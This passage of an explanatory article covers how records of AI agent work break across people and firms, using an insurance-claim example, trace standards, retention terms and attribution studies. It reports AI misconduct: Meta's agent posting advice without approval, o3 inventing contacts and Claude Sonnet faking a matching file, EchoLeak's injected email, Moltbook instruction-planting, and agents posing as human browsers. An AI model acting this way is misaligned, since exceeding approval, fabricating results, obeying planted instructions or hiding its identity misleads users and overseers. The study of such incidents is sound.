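
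Lamport's "happened before" relation rules out very few possible influences here, because a person is in effect one process that runs for years. Everything the adjuster had ever read or heard before typing 9,400 counts as a possible influence on that figure.

A developer could add span links from the adjuster's action to every document the adjuster had opened that day. This would produce a list of possible sources, perhaps a long one, without showing which ones mattered. It would also omit the telephone call and the car from three weeks ago. A shorter list would be more useful, but somebody would have to choose what to include. The adjuster could do so by naming the source of the figure when entering it, but this takes time on every claim and works only if the adjuster knows the source.

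Aranda and Venolia found that interviews were the best source for undocumented events, but only if held before people forgot. Participants may also have a narrow view of events. Half of the survey respondents reported four or fewer people directly involved in their bug, and nobody reported more than 15. In the detailed case studies, three of the ten bugs involved more than 15 people. The comparison is loose because the survey covered different bugs, but Aranda and Venolia think their investigation uncovered more of the people involved than participants usually notice.

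### The incident at Meta

A case at Meta shows how an agent's output can cause damage when a person acts on it. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the case, based on internal communications and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* added company statements in March 2026.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee then acted on the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, Meta employees could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta classified the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and said that "no user data was mishandled".

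Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". If so, a standard trace of the agent's run would probably show the analysis and the post with no error, although it should also show that no approval came before the post. The change that exposed the data would appear in a different system's records, presumably under the employee's name. The two records would share no identifier, because the advice passed between the systems through a person who read it on a screen.

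The employee had also replied in the forum thread. Clayton cited this reply, along with a disclaimer in the footer, as evidence that the employee knew the advice came from a bot. The reply is also useful to an investigator because it proves that the employee had seen the thread. Many people follow forum advice without replying. If the employee had done so, the best remaining evidence would have been the employee's own memory and a log of who had opened the page, if the forum kept one.

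Clayton also said that the incident wouldn't have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or done other checks. This may be true, but it's hard to confirm from a trace, which records only operations that took place and so has no span for a check that nobody made. An investigator would have to know which checks were normal for such a change and then notice that one was missing.

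### The garage's telephone quote

The repair price in the insurance claim passed through three of these weak points within a few minutes. The garage gave it by telephone, the adjuster remembered it or wrote it on a scrap of paper, and the ticket did not require a source for it.

The insurer's telephone system may have logged a four-minute call to the garage that ended at 14:10, and the ticket's history shows that the price was entered at 14:12. An investigator with both records could reasonably guess that the price came from the call. The guess would be right, but the investigator would still have only the wrong figure. A recording of the call would settle the matter, though routine recording might lead people to discuss awkward subjects elsewhere.

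Patterson and colleagues list "readback", in which the listener repeats the information to check it, as a possible handoff method, but they didn't observe it in any of the four workplaces. Reading 4,900 back to the garage might not have helped the adjuster, who could have heard the figure correctly and mistyped it afterwards. If the adjuster had typed the figure into the ticket and read it back from there before hanging up, the garage could have objected.

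The garage might also have emailed a written quote after the call. It would have been a new message, with no In-Reply-To header, and no ticket number unless the adjuster had asked the garage to include it. The adjuster's inbox would then have contained the figure 4,900 while the ticket contained 9,400, and the agent would have had no reason to compare them. If the garage sent no email, the best place to look for the estimate is the garage's own computer, where it is probably filed under a job number the insurer has never seen.

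## Why traces stop at another firm's systems

The garage probably has no tracing system, but the payment firm may well have one. The insurer's trace will still usually end where the agent's instruction to pay leaves the insurer's systems, even though the instruction is sent as an ordinary web request with headers that can hold trace context.

### What the caller sees

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that run on a server. In the conference talk *The State of MCP Observability* (Volkov and Eckel, 2025), Volkov said that the view of the agent's work had "gone a little bit dark" since the agent gained MCP tools. Volkov works for Weights & Biases, which makes a tracing product called Weave, and Eckel co-founded Dylibso, which runs both MCP clients and servers. In one demonstration, Weave showed a call to a body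 mass index calculator and the call's duration, but nothing that happened inside the tool.

Eckel sorted servers by administrative domain, meaning who owns and operates them. A server that an agent's developer owns is inside the developer's domain even if it is in a distant data centre, while a server that GitHub or Stripe hosts is outside it.

The talk's example was an agent with the instruction "Read and summarize the top article on Hacker News", a technology news site. The agent calls a server that fetches web pages. In outline, these are the two traces it could produce:

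```
Another firm runs the server      The developer runs the server

agent's run                       agent's run
└── fetch page                    └── fetch page
                                      ├── web requests (about 350 ms)
                                      └── convert page to Markdown
```

The single span on the left shows whether the call was slow or returned an error. But if the agent summarises the wrong article, the developer can't tell from this span whether the server fetched an old copy of the page or lost some of the text while converting it. The server may also have called other firms' services without the developer knowing.

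The language model is often an outside service too. If the insurer's agent uses a model that OpenAI hosts, every `chat` span in the trace also stops at OpenAI's systems. The claim then crosses an organisational boundary each time the agent decides what to do next, as well as when it pays.

A trace can stop at the boundary with another firm's systems for four common reasons. The trace identifier may not arrive, the other firm may choose to start a new trace, it may not share its spans, or one of the firms may have deleted its records.

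### The identifier doesn't arrive

MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, according to Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*. To join them, a developer has to pass the trace context in a metadata field of each tool call. Eckel got this to work for the page-fetching server, but had to work below the programming library's usual interface. Langfuse notes that separate traces can be useful when different teams manage the client and the server.

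Trace headers also come in several formats. Datadog's *Trace Context Propagation*, the documentation for a widely used tracing product, lists Datadog's own format, the W3C format and an older one called B3, among others. If the insurer sends only W3C headers and the payment firm's software reads only B3, the payment firm will start a new trace. Datadog's libraries avoid some of these mismatches by checking for both Datadog and W3C headers by default. According to the documentation, a trace can also break when a program reads messages from a queue, because some libraries lose the context there.

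Senders sometimes have reasons to leave out trace headers. W3C tells application owners to keep confidential information out of the tracestate header or to remove that header from requests to external systems. Removing it doesn't affect the trace-id, which travels in the traceparent header, but a firm that filters headers at its border could easily remove traceparent as well. In a web browser, a call to another site can fail if that site's rules don't allow the extra headers.

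### The other firm starts a new trace

The payment firm may receive requests from thousands of clients. If it continues every trace that arrives, it lets outsiders choose the identifiers in its own records and influence how much it records. W3C describes several risks of passing trace context between organisations:

- **Linking a caller's requests.** A firm that receives two requests with the same trace-id may use one to guess who sent the other. For example, the insurer might ask a car-valuation service for a price without naming the driver, then send the driver's name in a later request. The shared trace-id would connect them.
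- **Leaked information.** The tracestate header may reveal which version of monitoring software the caller runs, and an attacker could use this to plan something larger. If a service copies trace headers into its responses, they may also reach outsiders.
- **Forged identifiers.** An attacker can give unrelated requests the same trace-id. The receiver's tracing system then piles them into one trace, which makes the data unusable.
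- **Forced recording costs.** An attacker could mark every request as "recorded" in the last field of traceparent. A service that always followed the caller's choice would then slow down under the extra work or run up a large bill with its tracing supplier.

The field behind the last of these risks is also useful at organisational boundaries. An outside service can use it to record the same requests that the caller recorded, so that the caller can get help with any of them later. W3C therefore treats the field as a recommendation. The receiver may override it, since even an honest caller's software may have a bug, and the receiver may be too busy to record everything.

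W3C doesn't think these risks justify restarting every trace. It calls the privacy concerns about traceparent "theoretical rather than practical" and asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. A firm can instead set trust boundaries, based on how far it trusts each connection. For example, it might restart traces only for login requests to or from outside services, or continue traces only for callers that have proved who they are. It can also limit how many requests it records. The case for a restart looks stronger where strangers can send requests, because forgery and cost then become practical problems. These risks are much lower when the caller is an insurer with a contract and a login.

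Datadog gives each service three ways to handle the headers it receives:

| Setting | What the receiver does | What remains of the caller's identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| continue (the default) | adds its spans to the caller's trace | the caller's span is the parent |
| restart | starts a new trace | a span link to the caller's span |
| ignore | starts a new trace | nothing |

The restart setting is a reasonable compromise because the payment firm controls its own trace-ids but keeps a reference to the insurer's. That reference is in the payment firm's records, though, and the insurer's own trace would look the same under all three settings. If the insurer's investigator supplied the trace-id, the payment firm's engineers could search for a span link containing it. With "ignore", they would have to search by time, amount or payment number.

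### The spans stay in the other firm's store

If the insurer sends the header and the payment firm continues the trace, every span on both sides has the same trace-id. But each firm still sends its spans to its own tracing store, so neither can see the whole tree. The insurer's viewer shows the payment request with nothing beneath it, and the payment firm's viewer shows that firm's work beneath a parent span that isn't in its store.

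Volkov and Eckel stress that a joined trace needs both a shared identifier and a shared store. If the firms share only the identifier, an investigator knows what to ask for, but somebody at the other firm has to look it up.

The payment firm has good reasons not to give the insurer access to its trace store. Its spans could reveal how its fraud checks work or how its internal network is laid out, and they are stored with the spans of other customers, some of whom may compete with the insurer. The firm would have to filter the spans before sharing any.

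Some providers have begun to share part of what they record. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a beta feature that exports OpenTelemetry spans to a service of the customer's choice. A firm whose agent uses Anthropic's Claude models could therefore see somewhat more than a single opaque span per call. The provider still decides which operations get a span, and an export that starts after an incident may not include the spans from it.

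### Firms delete their records at different times

An insurer may keep a claim file for years, while the outside services its agent used may delete their records within weeks. These are the main retention terms of two model providers in late 2026, according to their own documentation:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls to a model | abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; one main interface, the Responses API, also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | no prompts or outputs by default, but 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models (versions 5 to 5.2) |
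| Saved conversations or agent sessions | until the customer deletes them | until the customer deletes them |
| Zero retention | for approved customers | by arrangement, but not for Fable and Mythos unless Anthropic authorises it |
| Longer retention | where the law requires it or to prevent harm | where the law requires it, and up to two years for flagged content |

According to Anthropic's help page *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company stores API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, with some exceptions.

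These periods suit the providers' purposes. OpenAI keeps its abuse logs to enforce its usage policies, and the logs may include data the customer never had, such as the output of classifiers that screen requests. The customer can keep its own copy of prompts and answers, but OpenTelemetry doesn't record them by default. If the insurer keeps the default settings and the driver complains after six weeks, there may be no copy of the model's instructions left.

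The terms also depend on the model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that, for their most advanced models, Anthropic had introduced its 30-day rule for business customers, while OpenAI was testing a system designed to detect misuse across related requests without retaining the customer's data. A business that values confidentiality will probably prefer zero retention. An investigator would then depend entirely on the business's own records.

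Both providers' documented retention policies exclude data that the agent sends to third-party tools, which may follow other policies. An agent that uses one model provider and five tool servers may therefore leave records on seven retention schedules, counting the firm's own. The full set of records is available only until the shortest retention period ends.

### The Gradient Institute's account

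*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common rules. The insurer and the payment firm are in the second setting because they have a contract.

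The report calls one risk in that setting "cross-organisational opacity". Neither firm can inspect how the other's agents are designed or configured, or what they are doing at a given moment. Each firm's logs, identity systems and monitoring also stay inside that firm and aren't compatible with the other's by default. This can lead to a "broken attribution chain", in which agents from different organisations interact and nobody can join the records needed to reconstruct what happened.

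In a broken attribution chain, each firm may have complete logs of its own agents' work, whereas the adjuster's telephone call left almost no record. Reid and colleagues attribute the break to missing infrastructure and propose shared identities and signed logs to repair it. These might well solve the problem of logs being stored separately, but they wouldn't recover records that a firm had already deleted.

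A fault can therefore spread between firms while looking minor in each. The report gives the example of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where a risk assessment found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts that agents would read. If an agent followed such an instruction and passed it on, its owner might notice only an unexpected request, and the next firm only an oddly worded message. Either firm's records alone would give little reason to look further.

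Records joined across firms could still mislead, because firms may use the same word differently. One firm's system could mark a payment "authorised" because a person approved it, while another's could do so because the account had enough money. The report is an analytical framework based on published research and practitioner interviews, so it doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

### Whether outsiders can tell that an agent is acting

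An investigator at the receiving firm may not know that a request came from an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documentation for 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found no documented default practice, for 21 of them, of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI.

Websites normally identify visitors by their network address and by a "user agent" string, a line of text naming the visiting software. Only seven of the 30 agents had published stable versions of both for websites to check against. Six explicitly used strings like those of the Chrome browser and addresses like those of homes or local machines, so their visits looked like a person's. One agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm that they came from that product. The signature doesn't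 by itself show which user or task was behind a request.

These figures come from documentation rather than tests of the agents, so some developers may disclose more in practice than they publish. The figures are also almost a year old, and these products change quickly. But the issue has already caused disputes. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user.

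If an agent looks like a person using a browser, the receiving firm's logs will record it as one. Even if those logs are complete, they might lead an investigator to look for the wrong kind of cause.

### The Horizon records

The British Post Office case shows what can happen when a supplier holds records that others need. Post Office branches use Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu. The Post Office took legal action against many postmasters, who run the branches, over money that Horizon showed as missing. Courts and Parliament have since overturned hundreds of convictions. The case raises the same questions of access and retention as traces of AI work, although it doesn't involve AI agents or distributed tracing.

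*Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, given to the public inquiry by Fujitsu director William Paul Patterson (2023), describes the records. From the start, the contract required Fujitsu to keep an audit trail of "all Transactions and Events" that nobody could alter or delete. To see older records, the Post Office sent Fujitsu an "audit record query". A Fujitsu analyst then extracted the files, exported selected fields to a spreadsheet and posted the spreadsheet on a CD.

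In October and November 2005, the Post Office was suing Lee Castleton, the former postmaster of the Marine Drive branch, and requested the branch's data from the first three months of 2004. Fujitsu had kept audit data for only 18 months until January 2004, when the two companies extended the period to seven years. Under the old rule, all of the requested data would already have been due for deletion.

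A seven-year retention period was still too short for the inquiry. In 2023, it asked Fujitsu for the original records behind a spreadsheet of transactions at the branch on 2 February 2004. They were no longer in the archive, because Fujitsu and the Post Office had suspended deletion in 2014, which saved data only from about June 2007 onwards. A search elsewhere found a CD with some of the branch's original records, but they began on 12 March, so Fujitsu couldn't provide the originals needed to check the spreadsheet.

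In May 2001, while answering a query, Fujitsu discovered that six days of data from August 2000 were missing from the archive. The fault had gone unnoticed for about nine months. Tapes had failed at both of Fujitsu's data centres, and a courier then lost one of the tapes on its way to be examined. Other archived sources reduced the gap to one day.

The inquiry also asked whether the data Fujitsu supplied was enough for a postmaster to tell if Horizon was working correctly. Patterson answered that Fujitsu could not confirm it was enough on its own. A postmaster like Castleton was in a weak position because the request for data went through the Post Office, the other party in the case. Fujitsu's process documents don't show how much of the spreadsheet the Post Office passed on to him.

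Access was still slow two decades later. The Post Office's *Letter from BSFf to Inquiry relating to process of making ARQ request* (2024) explains that the Post Office could look up the latest 12 months of data itself but had to ask Fujitsu for anything older. The contract covered 720 requests a year, and Fujitsu charged £225 for each one beyond that. Replies typically took two to six weeks, with a two-week fast track for requests that supported postmasters' claims. Fujitsu had agreed to stop charging extra for those under the main compensation scheme. In *Email chain between Daniel Walton, Simon Oldnall and others* (2024), Oldnall, the Post Office's branch technology director, warned that a growing backlog of requests was "potentially delaying Postmaster redress".

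Horizon is an extreme case because the dispute lasted so long and the consequences were so severe. Many firms would answer a partner's question within days. But Horizon's customer had a contractual right to an audit trail from the first day and still couldn't get the original records when they mattered most. Most firms that connect an agent to an outside tool have probably negotiated much weaker rights.

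### The payment firm's records

Suppose the driver complains that the 9,400 never arrived. In the insurer's trace, the payment request took 0.8 seconds, and the span ended when the payment firm replied "accepted", with a payment number. The payment firm may have held the money overnight for a fraud check, or the driver's bank may have returned it because the account number was wrong. Either would have happened after the span ended.

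The payment firm starts its own trace for each request and keeps a span link to the insurer's trace. Its engineers could probably find the payment from either the trace-id or the payment number, but if they delete traces after 30 days, only the payment number will work after that. The investigator would have to write to the firm's support desk and wait for someone to look.

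## What the gaps do to the reconstruction of an incident

An investigator needs a record of all six links to follow the claim from the driver's email to the payment firm's records. Software links are much more likely to leave a record than human links are.

### The odds of a complete chain

Say that each of the four software links survives in the record 95% of the time, and each of the two human links 30% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the links fail independently. The chance of a complete chain is the six probabilities multiplied together:

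0.95⁴ × 0.3² ≈ 0.073

Only about 7 claims in 100 would leave a complete chain. Improving the software links would raise that only slightly, to 8.6% if each link survived 99% of the time and to 9% if they all always survived. Raising only the survival rate of the human links, from 30% to 60%, would bring it to 29%.

The number of fragments is just as easy to work out. The six links join seven pieces of record: the email's arrival, the agent's first run, the policy lookup, the ticket, the garage's quote, the agent's resumed run and the payment firm's work. These form a tree, so each broken link adds exactly one fragment. The average number of fragments is one plus each link's chance of breaking:

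1 + (4 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.7) = 2.6

| Software links survive | Human links survive | Complete chains | Average fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 7.3% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 30% | 8.6% | 2.44 |
| 95% | 60% | 29% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 60% | 35% | 1.84 |

Real links probably don't fail independently. An adjuster in a hurry might skip the notes on both the call and the approval. If the two human links always survived or failed together, 24% of chains would be complete instead of 7.3%. The average number of fragments would still be 2.6, because it depends only on how often each link fails.

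An investigator may not need every link. Tracing the 9,400 from the payment firm back to the garage takes only the last three, but two of those are the human links, so the chance of success is still only about 9%.

### Measured losses in software traces

Measurements exist for software links. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, analysed 6.5 million traces that Meta collected on one day in December 2022. Meta's applications run on many small programs called services, more than 18,500 according to DOCC Lab, the research group behind the study. The traces covered three types of request, which dealt with advertisements, notifications and the ranking of posts.

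When one service called another that left no record, Meta's tracing system put a placeholder in the trace. Records were missing because Meta limited how much it recorded, some records were lost, and some services had no tracing. Some placeholders stood for databases, where that branch of the trace would normally have ended anyway. For most placeholders, the researchers couldn't tell which service was missing or what it had gone on to do.

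Losses were greatest in long chains. In the ranking traces, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended in a placeholder. The average ranking trace was only 2.3 levels deep, though, so most did not have this problem. The researchers had also picked important types of request, in which services were likely to pass on trace context properly, so losses may have been worse elsewhere at Meta.

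Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, checked traces that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had published for researchers. Discarding every trace with inconsistent records would have left 58% of the 2021 traces and 86% of the 2022 traces. A repair program called Casper raised these figures to 84% and 98.6% by using information recorded more than once. Software that followed Alibaba's specification ignored the inconsistencies and built traces of the wrong size and shape.

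If each link has the illustrative 95% chance of surviving, the chance that all four software links survive is 81%, which lies between Alibaba's two figures for unrepaired traces. The comparison is loose because Alibaba's traces vary in length, and tracing may have improved since 2022. But Casper worked because Alibaba's systems had recorded some facts twice, and there may be no record of the adjuster's telephone call.

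### Four errors that gaps produce

An investigator usually starts from the damage and works backwards. At a gap the search stops, and the last person or program it reached looks like the source of the error. On the insurance claim, the likely conclusion changes with each record that the investigator manages to connect to the payment:

| Connected records | Where the 9,400 seems to come from | Likely conclusion |
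|---|---|---|
| the agent's resumed run | the agent's call to the payment tool | the language model made up the amount |
| also the approval | the agent's request, which the adjuster approved | the adjuster failed to check the agent's figure |
| also the ticket | the price field | the adjuster or the garage got the price wrong |
| also the garage's estimate of 4,900 | somewhere between the call and the ticket | the adjuster misheard or mistyped the price |

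The conclusion in the top row could lead the insurer to spend money replacing the language model or rewriting its instructions, and the next mistyped price would still go through. Agents are especially likely to be wrongly blamed because they are often the best-recorded participants. Investigators can also miss an agent's role. When the Meta employee acted on an agent's bad advice, the change that exposed the data was presumably recorded under the employee's name.

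Gaps can also hide the corrections people make. Suppose the agent misreads a policy and recommends refusing a valid claim. The adjuster notices and calls a colleague, who approves the claim in another system. The agent's trace shows no errors and the claim ends correctly, so the agent seems to have done well. A manager relying on such records might decide that the adjuster's check was unnecessary. Traces can also miss corrections made after the damage. If somebody phones the payment firm in time to stop the 9,400, the insurer's trace will still show an overpayment. Public databases of AI incidents don't make up for this, because they mostly contain harms that became public. As Reid and colleagues point out, they lack the subtler failures that firms discover internally.

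A third error is to count one case as several. At 2.6 fragments per claim, 1,000 claims produce about 2,600 traces. If ten claims are overpaid, the error rate is 1% per claim but appears to be about 0.4% if each trace is counted as a claim. A failure that shows up in two fragments might instead be counted as two incidents. Long waits can split a trace even if no identifier is lost. Huye and colleagues explain that Meta's system closed a trace after a period without new records and put any later records into another session. Its automatic analysis used only the first session.

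The last error is to treat easily traced work as typical. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims, and the agent settles half of them alone through four software links. The other half also have the two human links. About 407 of the automatic claims would leave a complete chain, but only 37 of the adjusters' claims would. Adjusters would handle half of the claims but appear in only 8% of the complete traces. Anyone who studied only those traces would learn very little about how adjusters and agents work together, where many of the problems may be. The links in bug records may be similarly biased towards careful employees.

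### Experiments on finding the faulty step

Several research groups have tested whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and find the step that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Who&When, their collection of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They called a step decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualified, they chose the earliest.

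Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to almost zero. The models in these tests, mainly GPT-4o, are now old, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous.

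The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not all the input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded that this made at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They then collected full records of 220 new failures from three agent systems and tested how hiding parts of the records affected attribution. With everything visible, their main method found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it found the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%. Hiding the inputs alone caused most of the drop. Re-running the system from a suspected step to test the diagnosis raised step accuracy to 33%.

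Chen and colleagues explain that a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what each agent knew when it acted. A reader therefore can't distinguish an agent that reasoned badly from one that received bad information. In the case of the payment of 9,400, the agent may have misread the ticket, or the ticket may have been wrong. Only a record of what the agent read would show which, and OpenTelemetry's default settings leave that out.

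*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five newer models on a fault much like the adjuster's. In each artificial run, an agent had to update a particular ticket, document or order. An early step selected a valid record, but the wrong one. The later steps carried out this choice correctly, and a final check found that the wrong record had changed.

Zhu and Pu gave the models several versions of the same runs. With the full record, the models almost always detected that something had failed, and they found the faulty step in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Another version kept only fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions. With that version, the models still detected nearly every failure but found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of their answers, they identified the later update, where the error had become visible, as the faulty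 step, which is the same mistake an investigator makes by blaming the agent for the 9,400.

| Experiment | What the researchers hid | Right step, full record | Right step, reduced record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | inputs and system description | 30% | 17% |
| Zhu and Pu, artificial runs | everything except general OpenTelemetry fields | 34–97% | 0–0.5% |
| Zhu and Pu, on Chen and colleagues' failures | the content of each step | 10–24% | 0% |

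In Zhu and Pu's experiments, hiding causal links harmed accuracy less than hiding content. Accuracy fell to zero for every model when they hid which record each step had selected. It was still 56–100% when they hid the links between parent and child steps, and some models did better than before. The models could often work out these links for themselves because every step was still there, in the right order and in a single run. A gap like the telephone call removes both the link and the content. None of these experiments removed a whole stretch of work or included a person's actions, so they don't measure how much harm such a gap does.

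Zhu and Pu also tested whether models report that the evidence is insufficient. They made pairs of runs that had different faulty steps but looked identical in the records given to the models. The only correct answer was that the evidence couldn't identify the cause, and the instructions allowed that answer. When the record was sparse, no model named a cause. When it was more detailed but still ambiguous, Claude Opus 5 named a single cause in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%, GPT-5.5 in 88%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first reduced the rates for the first three to 0%, 14% and 39%, but made no difference for the other two.

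In the insurance claim, too, two different versions of events would leave the same records at the insurer. In one, the garage says 4,900 and the adjuster types 9,400. In the other, the garage says 9,400 by mistake and the adjuster types it correctly. An investigator with only those records should say that the cause is unknown, but a thick file of logs, approvals and ticket changes could make it tempting to pick one version.

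### Three reasons why attribution fails

Missing records are only one of the three reasons Reid and colleagues give for why investigators can't always say which agent caused a failure:

- **Traceability:** the record of the chain is incomplete or in fragments.
- **Classification:** the record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
- **Diffuse causation:** there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

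Better record-keeping seems unlikely to solve the problem of classification by itself, although Reid and colleagues treat both classification and traceability as record-keeping problems. Fuller records helped in the experiments, but Chen and colleagues' main method still missed the decisive step in 70% of cases when given the full record.

Reconstruction is also difficult because people disagree about what makes a step decisive. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which in the insurance claim is the adjuster's typing. Chen and colleagues instead choose the missed check if someone later in the chain had the job of catching the mistake and could still have fixed it. Under their rule, the fault might lie with the approval, although the approval page had no second figure to check against. Having every span wouldn't settle which rule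 to use.

The same problem arose between AI agents alone in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event in 2025, one of which, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name instead of replying that no list existed. The agents took the file as proof that the list was real and searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The first error was o3's invention, but Claude Sonnet had the best chance to stop it, and the empty file caused much of the harm.

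Diffuse causation is harder still. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many shopping agents look for the cheapest supplier. When one supplier cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. It then raises its price to cope with the demand, so they all move to the next supplier, and the cycle repeats. Each agent did what its owner wanted, so blaming any one of them would be arbitrary. Reid and colleagues say such an outcome can only be attributed to the agents as a group. They advise organisations to decide in advance who is accountable, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards.

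### Testing whether reviewers can reconstruct a case

An organisation can find out how badly gaps affect its own investigations before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend periodically asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished work. The reviewers explain what happened and why, what evidence was used and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the reconstruction is, how long the reviewers took to understand the case, how many handoffs they missed and how confident they were.

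The insurer could try this with 20 recent claims. While the reviewers worked from the ordinary records, a second team would call the garages and interview the adjusters before they forgot the details. Comparing the two accounts would show which links tend to be missing from the records. The reviewers' confidence matters as much as their accuracy, because a reviewer who is wrong but certain may close the case, when doubt would probably have led them to ask for more evidence.

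The main difficulty is knowing what actually happened, so that there is something to compare against. If the second team relied on the same incomplete records, both teams could make the same mistake and the test would still give a perfect score. The insurer could avoid this by planting cases whose right answer is known from the start, as Reid and colleagues suggest for testing whether human overseers catch errors. For example, it could arrange for a garage to quote one price and an adjuster to enter another, then stop the claim before any money was paid.

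### What investigators need to see

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent and makes the point that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk. To learn from an incident, investigators need details that reports often lack. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group these details under three headings:

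- **Activity logs:** the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, including the model's written reasoning, with times and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact version of the agent, a history of changes to it and, for serious incidents, a way to run it again under the same conditions.
- **Tool information:** what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, how it got access and what state the tool was in before and after.

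They match these details to three types of cause. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors include unclear tasks, faulty tools and bad information. The third type, which they call cognitive errors, covers visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, without implying that an agent thinks like a person. A gap can lead an investigator to assign an incident to the wrong type. Without the garage's quote, an investigator might decide the agent misunderstood the ticket, when the problem was bad information in it.

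Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for this evidence with EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public reports describe what happened, but not why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have failed to recognise them as malicious, or recognised that they were and complied anyway. These faults could need different repairs, and investigators would have to see the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to tell which one occurred.

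Some evidence may be gone by the time anyone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins, with longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions. They also note that no secure system exists for sharing sensitive incident data between organisations, and that uncertainty about liability discourages firms from keeping full records. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for the chain of events behind a serious incident only "as far as it is reconstructable", so a firm with poor records would have less to report.

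The list mainly covers the agent, its software and its tools, so an insurer could supply everything on it and still have no record of the adjuster's call to the garage.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose a test to establish whether anyone could have stopped or corrected an action, as well as what happened. It follows a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation (the chance for someone affected to challenge the result). All seven have to refer to the same action. For instance, a customer can't use even an excellent appeals process without some way to identify the decision in question.

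Shi and DiFranzo looked for these stages in 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers. Traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, checkpoints in 6, independent validation in 4, recovery in 2 and contestation in 1. They deliberately chose technically detailed documents, so the sample isn't representative, and firms may have safeguards they don't publish. Still, the large difference suggests that developers explain how to record an agent's actions far more often than how to correct them.

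The early stages go well for the payment of 9,400 if the insurer keeps the full approval record. Validation fails because it requires evidence that doesn't depend on whoever acted, and the insurer's software checked the payment only against the adjuster's own figure. Recovery would mean getting 4,500 back from the driver. At the contestation stage, an overpaid driver has little reason to complain. If a driver were underpaid, they could quote a claim number, and the insurer's staff would have to find the right payment, the approval and the source of the price from that number alone.

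## Carrying an identifier across the boundary

The most direct way to prevent a gap is to send an identifier with the work. The identifier might be the trace context or just a claim number, and it can travel in a message's metadata, a ticket or a phone call. An investigator can use it to ask the other side for the right records, but the records stay with the other side. A few newer methods send the records across too.

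### Trace context inside MCP messages

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has a standard place for trace context. The proposal *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (SEP-414; Cole, 2025) recorded what the protocol's C# library and several other tools were already doing. The changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists it among the minor changes in the 28 July revision.

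MCP messages can include a field for metadata, `_meta`. SEP-414 puts the traceparent, tracestate and baggage values there. If the payment firm offered its service as an MCP tool, the agent's instruction might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_claim",
    "arguments": { "amount": 9400 },
    "_meta": {
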